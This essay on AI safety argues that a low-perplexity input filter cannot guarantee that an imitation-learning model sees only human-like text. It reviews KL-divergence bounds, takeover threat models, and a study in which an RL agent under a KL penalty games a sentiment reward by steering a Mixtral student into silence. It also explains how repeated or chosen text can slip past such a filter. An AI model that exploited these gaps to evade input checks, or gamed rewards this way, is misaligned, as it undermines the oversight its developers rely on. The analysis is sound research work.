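# Why low perplexity does not mean an input lies within the human text distribution

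## The safety argument and the job it gives to an input filter

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its perplexity on a passage is low when it gave high probabilities to the words that came next. Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models. But because language models learn from human writing, perplexity also looks like a test of whether a text resembles human writing, and such a test might fill a gap in an AI safety argument.

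The safety argument is that a model which learns only to imitate people will behave roughly as people do. This argument is strongest when the model's input looks like something a person wrote. If the input is a string that no person would ever produce, the training data contain no human behaviour for the model to copy. An input filter, which decides whether to accept an input before the model runs, could in principle keep such strings out, and low perplexity is an obvious criterion for accepting an input.

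### Imitation learning for text

In imitation learning, a program (the imitator) learns to act from records of people (the demonstrators) acting. For text, the records are documents and an action is the choice of what to write next. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that nobody has to label the data, because every word in a document comes with the words before it.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters, adding the most frequent pair of neighbouring units as a new unit, and repeating this until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Because each character is also a token, the model can accept any string as input, including gibberish.

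During training, the model receives the beginning of a human document and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the author wrote next slightly more probable. To generate text, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process with the longer text.

P is the human text distribution, which gives the probability that the human demonstrators would produce each possible text. Nobody knows P, and developers only have samples from it. Q is both the imitator and the distribution over texts that it defines. If training succeeded completely, Q would equal P.

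### Likelihood, surprisal and perplexity

The likelihood of a text is the probability Q gives to it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. Take the sentence "The cat slept." and count the full stop as a token. With invented but not outlandish probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal in nats |
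|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| slept | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The likelihood is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the unit is the nat. The surprisals add up to 9.90 nats for the whole sentence, an average of 2.48 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

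perplexity = exp(9.90 / 4) ≈ 11.9

Serrano and colleagues read this number as a branching factor, meaning that Q's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among about twelve equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when Q gives every token in the text a probability of 1. There is no highest value, but every text's value is finite because language models in practice give every token a probability above zero. A filter therefore can't work by rejecting only texts to which Q gives zero probability, so someone has to choose a perplexity threshold.

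Because perplexity is an average, one improbable word affects it less in a long text than in a short one. Replacing "cat" with a word a hundred times less probable, while keeping the other three probabilities the same, raises the sentence's perplexity from 11.9 to 37.6. A single swap of this kind in a 400-token text raises the perplexity by just over one per cent.

Surprisal and perplexity can describe a single text. Cross-entropy and KL divergence describe two distributions. The cross-entropy of P and Q is the average surprisal under Q of texts drawn from P:

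H(P, Q) = − Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

where the sum runs over all texts x. Counted per token, it is the logarithm of perplexity on human text, and Serrano and colleagues note that it is the quantity developers usually minimise in training. Some of it would remain even if Q were perfect, because people are not fully predictable. That remainder is the entropy of P, written H(P). The rest is the KL divergence, the average extra surprisal that comes from predicting draws from P with Q:

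KL(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same, and its value depends on their order. Suppose people answer a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, which gives P, while Q gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 nats and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37 nats. Computing either one exactly requires P, which nobody has for human text. A filter has only one text and the probabilities Q assigns to it.

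### Why an imitator of humans might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the fullest statement of the safety argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an essay in *AI Magazine*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everybody die would therefore fail to imitate humans on both counts, and anyone could tell the difference. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, so it is unlikely to do this.

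Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to make each step of the story plausible, because training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, which they regard as a safe target. They spend most of the essay rejecting six such stories. Several involve a subroutine inside the imitator that pursues its own goals. The two relevant to inputs have more to do with the contexts the imitator encounters.

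David Krueger raised the first objection. In some contexts, the recorded human actions may happen to match the best possible actions for some goal. The simplest description of those records might then be "achieve the goal optimally", and an imitator that learned this description could pursue the goal by seizing power in a similar context. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to model all of its data, and that a model that acts like a human nearly everywhere but like a perfect optimiser in a few special contexts is an odd and cumbersome account of that data. They add that no human has ever behaved optimally in the relevant sense, which would include taking over the world to make sure the goal is achieved.

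The other story, which they take from the writer Gwern Branwen, begins with a prompt that opens a tale about a superintelligent AI. The imitator continues the tale, and the AI in it conquers the world. The reply is that the imitator continues the tale as a human author would. Human authors can describe a takeover in outline, but none can write a plan that would work, so the imitator won't either. I find this reply convincing for the case it addresses.

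 People do write stories of this kind, so the training data contain many examples of how they go on.

Cohen and Hutter set no condition on inputs. They describe the trained network as predicting human actions "in arbitrary contexts". But in a context unlike anything in the training data, whether the network imitates well depends on how it generalises, and the essay's core argument makes no claim about that.

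They argue only that imitators would very likely not cause human extinction. This is consistent with imitators doing a good deal of lesser harm, as people do, and with an imitator outperforming every human at some task.

A stronger claim is that an imitator's ability stops at the human level. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes an early version of this claim, saying that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source and that superhuman results typically come from carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also finds no reason to believe that a pure imitator would generalise beyond the ability of the people it imitates. Both works treat this limit as a drawback because it makes imitators less useful. Having no reason to expect superhuman ability is a fair ground for doubting a product's usefulness, but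 it is a weak safety guarantee.

The human behavioural bound lies between these two claims. Under this bound, the imitator does only what some human demonstrator might have done in the same context. Together with Cohen and Hutter's two observations about humans, the bound makes extinction unlikely, but it does not quite limit the imitator's ability. For example, a chess program that always plays the best move any of a thousand club players would have found would beat all of them, even though each of its moves is one that a club player might have made.

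Eliezer Yudkowsky argues directly against the ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). His example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the page picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicting the page from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is very hard for large primes. He grants that the GPT models will not manage this, but the training objective would reward them if they did. Commenters objected that a harder training task does not settle what kind of system training produces. The example still bears on the behavioural bound, because a predictor that factored the number would write exactly what the human wrote in the same textual context, without knowing the primes beforehand. A model's text can therefore match human text even when it relies on an ability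 humans lack, and nothing in the training data indicates how the model would use that ability on an input no human would write.

The company Conjecture proposes a different way to get a human-level bound, called cognitive emulation. Its researchers want a chess program, for example, to play well by thinking the way a strong human player does. They also want to build such systems from parts that engineers understand well enough to predict what the whole can do. The design would then create the bound without an input filter. The proposal is meant to replace black boxes such as language models trained end to end on text. Conjecture concedes that human thinking may fail under extremely unfamiliar conditions, so even a faithful emulation would need to stay in circumstances people know something about.

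The safety argument concerns pure imitators, but developers train the leading systems of 2026 further after the predictive stage, using reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive "base policy". The safety argument applies at most to that base policy. Cohen and Hutter themselves distinguish imitators from long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible, which they consider a real extinction risk. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the question of what a purely predictive model could do was academic by 2024, though still good practice for harder questions.

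### The repaired argument

Defenders of imitation know that unfamiliar inputs are a problem. Cole Wyeth writes in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that the model has to keep acting like the person in new circumstances and over long runs, and that this is hard. He looks to better learning methods to solve this. His longer plan, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, calls for the learning itself to take place in a very carefully constructed environment, so that the model has to predict only the human and not the outside world.

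A filter would be a cheaper repair. Instead of making the imitator faithful everywhere, it would restrict the imitator to the places where it is already faithful. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On inputs drawn from P, the imitator stays within the human behavioural bound.
2. The filter accepts only inputs drawn from P.
3. Therefore the filtered system stays within the human behavioural bound.

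Premise 1 is a claim about training. It is much weaker than Cohen and Hutter's reliance on good imitation in arbitrary contexts, but it matters a great deal whether it holds for each input or only on average. It also has to cover more than the prompt, because the filter runs once, before the imitator starts, and the imitator then adds its own tokens to the context. An early mistake can lead to text that no human would have written, which is one reason Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help.

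Premise 2 requires the filter to accept only inputs from P. Rejecting an ordinary human sentence makes the system less useful but no less safe. But if the filter accepts an input from outside P, premise 1 doesn't apply to that input and the conclusion no longer follows for it. A filter that rejected everything would satisfy premise 2 but be useless, so the practical question is whether any filter can accept a useful share of human text and nothing else, even when some users choose inputs to get past it.

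The perplexity version of the filter computes each input's perplexity under Q and accepts the input if its perplexity is below a threshold. Nobody seems to have published a defence of this filter as a way to secure the human behavioural bound. The repair is a reconstruction from parts that do have defenders. Its main appeal is that it needs little beyond the imitator, which already computes the probabilities.

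Developers use perplexity filters for another purpose, to choose training data from large collections of web text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) says they perform strongly at this task, but also that they are slow and that the underlying model is inherently unreliable on noisy or out-of-distribution samples. A few bad documents among millions do little damage in data selection, but a safety filter for inputs would have to be reliable on the out-of-distribution samples.

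The closest related work in safety is *Trust The Typical*, a method that learns the distribution of acceptable prompts and flags any prompt that deviates significantly from it. It needs no harmful examples for training, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. Like the repaired argument, it accepts what is familiar instead of listing what is dangerous. But it measures deviation in a semantic space, where position reflects a prompt's meaning, and it targets toxic prompts, jailbreaks and similar inputs. Success at catching those is little evidence that the accepted prompts keep an imitator within the behavioural bound.

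The case for using perplexity in premise 2 rests on a general rule from Serrano and colleagues that the more a text resembles the training data, the lower its perplexity should be. Premise 2 needs the converse, that a text with low perplexity must resemble human writing. The rule does not imply this, just as the fact that most doctors own a thermometer does not imply that most people who own one are doctors. Even in ordinary evaluation, a very low score does not necessarily indicate quality, and Serrano and colleagues advise checking whether the test text has leaked into the training data when perplexity comes close to 1.

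## What training guarantees about the probabilities a model assigns

Training raises the probability that Q gives to human text and lowers the probability of other text only indirectly. It can leave a particular non-human text more probable than anything a person would write, and a perplexity filter would accept that text.

### What the training loss penalises

Training lowers the loss, which is the average surprisal of the texts in the corpus. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that this is equivalent to lowering KL(P̂‖Q), where P̂ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N texts in the corpus a probability of 1/N and every other text a probability of zero. The loss is the cross-entropy of P̂ and Q, which equals the entropy of P̂ plus KL(P̂‖Q), and the entropy doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Because the corpus is a sample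 from P, minimising the loss on a large enough corpus is roughly the same as minimising KL(P‖Q).

The approximation can fail. A model with zero divergence from the empirical distribution would have memorised the corpus and would assign zero probability to all other human text. Networks mostly avoid this because they represent similar contexts similarly, so what they learn in one context transfers to new ones. Aboulalaâ points out that the training criterion does not determine whether Q ends up close to P. But suppose KL(P‖Q) is small.

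The formula for KL(P‖Q) weights each term by P(x). A term is large when people write a text that Q gives almost no probability, but it is zero for any text people never write, whatever probability Q gives it. Statisticians call the logarithmic loss "local" because it depends only on the probability given to the observed text, and no step of training compares a human text with a non-human one.

Training indirectly penalizes probability placed on non-human text, because probabilities must add up to 1. If Q puts a share δ of its probability on non-human text, only 1 − δ remains for human text. KL(P‖Q) is smallest when Q divides that remainder in proportion to P, and it then equals −ln(1 − δ). If δ is one per cent, the penalty is about 0.01 nats for the whole text, whatever its length. This is tiny compared with the 250 nats of total surprisal in a 100-token text that averages 2.5 nats per token.

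Language models assign some probability to text outside the human distribution. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes this as hedging. The loss on a word approaches infinity as its probability approaches zero, and it is hard to learn which words are impossible in a given context, so a model with a low loss spreads some probability over unexpected words in every context. Aboulalaâ adds that a network can't raise the probability of its training texts without also raising the probability of texts near them, which is what allows it to write new sentences.

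The divergence in the other direction, KL(Q‖P), weights each text by Q(x), so it would heavily penalise a model for assigning high probability to non-human text. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) observes that people who judge a model's samples are measuring something like KL(Q‖P), using their own judgment in place of P. Developers would need P to compute this divergence, and a model that minimises it tends to concentrate on the most common kind of text and neglect the rest.

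### A non-human text more probable than any human one

Suppose P is uniform over 1,000 human texts. Q gives each of them a probability of 0.0009, for a total of 0.9, and gives the remaining 0.1 to a single text that no human would write. Suppose also that every text is ten tokens long, so that we can calculate perplexities.

| Text | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Perplexity under Q |
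|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 1,000 human texts | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 2.02 |
| The non-human text | 0 | 0.1 | 1.26 |

The divergence that training minimises is small:

KL(P‖Q) = 1,000 × 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.0009) ≈ 0.105 nats

Yet the non-human text is 111 times as probable under Q as any human text. A filter with a threshold of 2.1 accepts all 1,001 texts. Tightening the threshold to 1.5 is worse, because the filter then accepts only the non-human text and rejects every human one.

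KL(Q‖P) is infinite here because Q assigns positive probability to the odd text and P assigns it zero. Even if P gave that text a probability of one in a billion, KL(Q‖P) would be about 1.75 nats, still more than sixteen times KL(P‖Q).

The problem is hard to notice from the training loss. In the example, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy of P, 6.91 nats, and Q's average loss is 7.01. For real text, nobody knows the entropy of P, so nobody knows how much of the loss is divergence. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy as the lowest loss that any of its models reached, about 0.71 bits per byte, but this is really an upper bound. If every model in the comparison put a tenth of its probability on non-human text, the estimate would include the extra loss this causes.

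A small loss does guarantee that most human text has low perplexity. Surprisal is never negative, so if human texts of a given length average 2.5 nats per token under Q, fewer than half of them can average more than 5. A filter with a generous threshold will therefore accept most human writing, which makes it useful. But its safety depends on Premise 2 of the repaired argument, which concerns what else the filter accepts.

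### How much probability can fall on non-human text

The best reply to the example is that a small KL(P‖Q) does restrict Q outside human text, by limiting how much probability can fall there in total. The standard result is Pinsker's inequality. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it:

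TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

P gives zero probability to the set of all texts that humans never write, so by Pinsker's inequality Q can give that set at most √(KL(P‖Q) / 2). In the example, this bound is 0.23 and the actual probability is 0.1. The indirect penalty gives a tighter bound for these texts, 1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q)), which equals 0.1 here, but Pinsker's inequality also covers texts that people write very rarely.

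So if KL(P‖Q) is close enough to zero, Q seldom generates anything inhuman. The strongest version of this reply has no dependence on the length of the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from an earlier theorem about models that developers fit by ordinary next-token prediction. If one of the candidate models is exactly P, then with probability at least 1 − η the fitted model satisfies

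D(P, Q)² ≤ 2 ln(M / η) / n

where M is the number of candidate models, n is the number of training texts, and D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The probability that Q generates a non-human text is at most D. More data makes the bound smaller, and a thousand-token text is no worse than a ten-token one.

The condition is hard to meet, since nobody expects any setting of a network's parameters to reproduce the distribution of human writing exactly. Aboulalaâ treats its absence as the general case. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it. In some sets of candidate models, one model is within a squared distance ε² of P, but next-token prediction picks another whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length of the text, until it reaches a constant. They also prove that no training objective that sums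 per-token losses can avoid this kind of growth in general.

Even when the condition is met, the bound is weak for large networks. A model with 175 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion possible settings. By that crude count, the bound on D would fall below 1 only after about four trillion training texts.

### Long texts

The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so small errors add up. Suppose Q is off by an average of 0.01 nats per token. At four bytes to a token, 0.71 bits per byte is about 2 nats per token, so the error is half a per cent of the estimated entropy, and Q is a very good model. Over 1,000 tokens the total is 10 nats, and Pinsker's bound is √5, or about 2.24. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing, and this is already true at 200 tokens, where it reaches 1. The tighter bound for texts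 that P rules out entirely never exceeds 1, but at 10 nats it still allows Q to put 99.995 per cent of its probability on non-human text. For that bound to guarantee a figure below one per cent over 1,000 tokens, the average error would have to be about 0.00001 nats per token, a thousand times smaller.

These are worst cases, and language models don't produce 99.995 per cent gibberish, but the drift is measurable. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the surprisal a model assigns to its own samples with the surprisal it assigns to human text. The two would be equal if the model matched P. The researchers tested four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. The surprisal of human text stayed flat or fell slightly over the length of a passage, while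 the surprisal of the models' own text kept rising.

Cao and colleagues found that larger models hardly reduced the error on prose. It shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 on the two prose datasets, against about −0.3 on code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times the data. Their explanation is that some rare words and concepts appear only once in the training data, however large the corpus, and when the model generates one of these, the rest of the text can go wrong.

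This drift is evidence against the defender's reply that almost all of Q's probability lies on human text. Training does not guarantee that claim for long documents, and measurements of the models' own samples count against it. The drift alone does not get text past the filter, because it runs towards text that is less predictable under Q, some of which a perplexity threshold might catch.

### Texts that someone chooses

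Even if the total is tiny, Pinsker's bound only limits how often a text drawn at random from Q is non-human. An input filter receives texts that users, attackers or other programs select, not random draws from Q, and they can send the same non-human text every time.

The gap between these two situations is enormous because every long text has a tiny probability. A 100-token human text with a perplexity of 12 has a probability under Q of 12⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁸. Suppose a non-human text of the same length has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Someone sampling from Q would need about 10³⁰ draws on average to see it, and it adds only about 10⁻³⁰ nats to the training loss, which is too little for any training run to detect or correct. Yet its perplexity is 2.0, and it is about 10⁷⁸ times as probable as the human text, so any threshold that accepts the human text also accepts it.

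So no realistic improvement in KL(P‖Q) closes the gap. Suppose a defender reduced the total probability of non-human text to 10⁻¹², which is unrealistically low. A single non-human text could still have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, because that is eighteen orders of magnitude below the total. The total meaningfully limits individual texts only when they are short enough for their probabilities to be large.

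### How many texts fall below a threshold

Q's probabilities also limit how many texts a filter can accept. A text of n tokens has a perplexity of k or less exactly when its probability is at least k to the power −n. The probabilities of all n-token texts add up to at most 1, so at most kⁿ of them can have a perplexity of k or less. A model that always divides its probability equally among k tokens reaches this limit, so no smaller limit holds for every model.

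For 100 tokens and a threshold of 8, the ceiling is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ texts. Aboulalaâ puts the number of possible 100-token texts at roughly 10⁴⁷⁰, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The filter therefore rejects all but a tiny fraction of possible strings, which is probably part of why low perplexity seems like such a demanding test. But the ceiling is still huge, and it counts human and non-human texts alike because the calculation does not use P.

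It also rises steeply with the threshold. "The cat slept." had a perplexity of 11.9 under the invented probabilities given earlier, so a developer who began with a threshold of 8 might raise it to 12 in order to accept such sentences. For four tokens, the ceiling goes from 4,096 texts to 20,736, about five times as many. For 100 tokens, it goes up by a factor of 1.5 to the power 100:

(12 / 8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷

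For 1,000 tokens the factor is about 10¹⁷⁶, so a seemingly small change to the threshold, made to avoid rejecting ordinary people, can let in an enormous number of other texts. The developer cannot tell from the ceiling how many additional texts Q actually places below the new threshold, or how many of those are human.

### Reinforcement learning against an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is the clearest demonstration of what happens when something searches for non-human text to which an imitator assigns high probability. Cohen and Hutter, who also made the safety argument, wrote it with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It was posted as a preprint in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025. The paper is about the KL penalty that keeps a reinforcement learning agent close to the imitator of humans it started as, in the hope that the agent will behave roughly like a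 human.

Let A be the distribution over texts that the agent produces. The penalty keeps KL(A‖Q) small, and predictive training keeps KL(P‖Q) small. For safety, we want KL(A‖P) to be small, so that the agent rarely does anything the humans would not do. But KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so keeping A and P both close to Q doesn't guarantee that they are close to each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any positive ε, KL(A‖Q) and KL(P‖Q) can both be at most ε while KL(A‖P) is infinite.

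To prove this, suppose the humans never take a certain action and the imitator takes it one time in 200, which adds only 0.005 nats to KL(P‖Q). If the agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(A‖Q) is zero, but the agent also takes that action one time in 200. This is the same as the worked example, with an action in place of a text.

Limiting total variation distance, the quantity in Pinsker's inequality, instead of KL doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues find that this limit works worse than a KL limit even when the imitator is perfect, because the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, including actions the humans would never take. A finite KL(A‖Q) does prevent the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under Q, but an imitator that hedges assigns zero probability to very few actions.

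### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for simple behaviour

Theorem 1 in the same paper shows how little the imitator may restrain the agent. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every computable rule that might have produced the record so far. Each rule starts with a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the length of its program in bits, so simpler rules count for more. As data come in, rules that predicted well gain weight, and the imitator predicts with the weighted mixture of all the rules. When the record consists of human actions, the mixture imitates those humans.

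Now let something happen that has never happened before in the record, and call it event E. For any level of reward short of the best attainable, there is a policy that does better than that level, as the mixture itself predicts rewards, and whose divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, so K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event E. U is the reward function. The number c, which determines when a search for a good policy can stop, is the target reward multiplied by the probability of the record so far. The constant d accounts for the length of the code for the search and a few "if" statements.

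The proof pairs each rule the imitator gives weight to with a second rule that makes the same predictions until E occurs and from then on predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the reward. The second rule's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. No amount of human data from before E can separate the two rules. When E occurs, rules that predict reward-seeking therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. An agent that starts seeking the reward at that moment diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits over the rest of its life.

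If Δ were, say, 30 bits, the total divergence would be about 21 nats, whether the agent goes on for a hundred steps or a million. Copying the imitator adds no divergence, so an agent with a fixed divergence allowance can save all of it until a suitable event comes along. More human data makes fewer events unprecedented, but the improvement is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still have trouble with unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

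Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that Solomonoff induction is impossible to run. They argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a flaw in it should make people wary as practical systems become more careful. This is a reason for suspicion, but a trained network does not necessarily reserve probability for impostor rules in the same way. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy lies close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that such a policy would be dangerous, based on other work on misspecified rewards.

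### The experiment with Mixtral

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent in conversations with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote a student's. A separate model scored each of the student's replies for positive sentiment from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

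Mixtral also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. Developers usually apply a fixed penalty for each token of divergence. Cohen and colleagues could not get this to work, because the agent either ignored the penalty or learned nothing. They instead built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had not learned to get much reward.

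The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the student tends to reply with nothing when the teacher says nothing. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish this pattern, and then needed almost none to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing between lines, to fit more rewards into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or force every reply to be empty, but the agent used nearly all of it on the same strategy, with moderate success.

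An agent within 10 nats of human behaviour could adopt a fixed habit only if at least one in about 22,000 (exp(10)) human conversations showed it. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that share of recorded conversations would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." From this judgment about what people write, they conclude that the agent's divergence from the humans was probably above 10 nats, while its divergence from the imitator was not.

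They then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Teacher judged better | Teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
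| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode to 512 tokens without raising the total divergence budget, which halved the divergence per token. Even so, the teacher's empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

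The experiment is small, with one base model and one toy reward, and the resulting behaviour was rude but not catastrophic. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, so the experiment does not test the theorem's claim that high-reward policies tend to be simple. It does support the part of the theorem that matters for a filter, which is that a real imitator gives simple, unhuman behaviour enough probability for an optimiser to find and use it.

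No published reply or direct follow-up to Cohen and colleagues' paper seems to have appeared. In a related paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough, an agent can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from. With light-tailed errors the penalty can work well, and the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. This failure comes from the reward, whereas Cohen and colleagues attribute the one they describe to the imitator and propose a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

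### From optimised outputs to chosen inputs

The paper is about outputs that an agent optimises. It contains no input filter, and its theorem does not involve perplexity, so applying its conclusions to inputs requires a separate argument.

The failure of the triangle inequality also applies to input filters, because it depends only on using Q as a substitute for P, which a filter does. The person or program that picks the input takes the agent's place. If they always submit the same text x, their distribution gives x a probability of 1, and its KL divergence from Q is the surprisal of x. A perplexity threshold of k on n tokens therefore permits a divergence of up to n ln k nats. For 256 tokens and a threshold of 12, this is about 636 nats, whereas the agent in the experiment needed only 20. Limiting the divergence to 20 nats would require a threshold of 1.08, and practically no human writing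 of that length would pass.

The comparison makes the filter look slightly worse than it is, because KL divergence allows for variety and a single text's surprisal doesn't. Someone who draws texts at random from Q has a divergence of zero, although each text has a surprisal of hundreds of nats. But a filter that scores one text at a time can't distinguish a random draw from the result of weeks of searching. It has to accept texts as unpredictable as ordinary human writing, and the sender can use that allowance for something else.

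The reward does not carry over to the filter, and there may not be anyone searching for inputs to which the imitator assigns too much probability. If all inputs come from people writing normally, nobody exploits that excess probability, but the inputs already come from P and the filter is unnecessary. The filter is useful only when some inputs come from elsewhere, and those are the inputs most likely to have been found by a search.

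The experiment also provides direct evidence about inputs, although Cohen and colleagues don't present it that way. The student was a pure imitator, and its input was a transcript that the agent had optimised. The student answered silence with silence, as people also do, so its behaviour doesn't violate the human behavioural bound. But the agent, using at most 20 nats, had steered the student into a context that hardly any pair of humans would have produced.

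The theorem carries over in a stronger form. If we replace the reward-seeking policy in the proof with a program that prints some fixed, simple text, the ideal imitator gives that text a probability of at least 2 to the power −Δ, whatever its length. With Δ at 30 bits again, the text has a total surprisal of no more than about 21 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is a perplexity of at most about 1.02, and the limit is lower for longer texts. Human writing keeps adding surprisal because people keep making choices that a reader can't foresee, whereas a simple pattern such as repetition adds little once the pattern is clear.

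## Repeated and templated text that scores as highly probable

Real language models, like the ideal predictor, give repeated text a high probability. When a passage repeats one sentence fifty times, the model predicts nearly every token after the first few copies, so its perplexity on the passage falls far below that of ordinary writing. Templates and legal boilerplate can also have low perplexity, partly because their wording repeats within a document and partly because it appears on many web pages.

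### How a model learns to copy

Human writing is full of repeated words. An article about a crater keeps using the crater's name, so a model that has just seen the name should expect it again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this tendency in over 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Within stretches of 1,024 tokens, the more often a word had already appeared, the more likely it was to appear again. Learning this pattern helps a model predict human text, so training favours it.

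Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. In the context "I love oranges. I love", a head can match the second "I love" to the first and raise the probability of "oranges", which followed the first. This works for nonsense as well as for names, quotations and set phrases, because the match doesn't depend on what the words mean. Each further copy of a sentence adds another match that points to the same next word.

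### Measurements on repeated sentences

Later work builds on a measurement that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) made in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They then took 1,000 sentences from held-out Wikipedia articles, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 sequences of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. They repeated each one up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model assigned to every token in every copy.

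After one repeat, more than 90 per cent of the tokens from all three sources, including the random tokens, were more probable than in the first copy. The probabilities kept rising with more copies and then levelled off. Sentences that were more probable at the start rose faster and ended higher, so the random ones gained least. In Wikitext-103, sentences repeat consecutively at a rate of only 0.02 per cent.

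The contrast between those two percentages is weaker than it looks, because the 0.02 per cent counts whole sentences and the 90 per cent counts tokens inside a sentence that the researchers had already begun to repeat. A person who read "I love oranges. I love" would also, rightly, raise their estimate of the chance that "oranges" comes next. The comparison shows that the model copied repeated sentences even though it had very few to learn from, but it does not show that the model's predictions inside a repeated passage are wrong.

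Yan and colleagues found a stronger effect in larger models. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.0. They then tested all the LLaMA models up to 65 billion parameters and seven models from OPT, an older Meta family, on 1,000 sentences from each of the same three kinds of source. Ten repeats sharply raised the probability of the sentence in every model. Even the probability of random tokens rose from near zero to close to one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the random sentences gained more than in the earlier study because these models were larger and trained on much more text.

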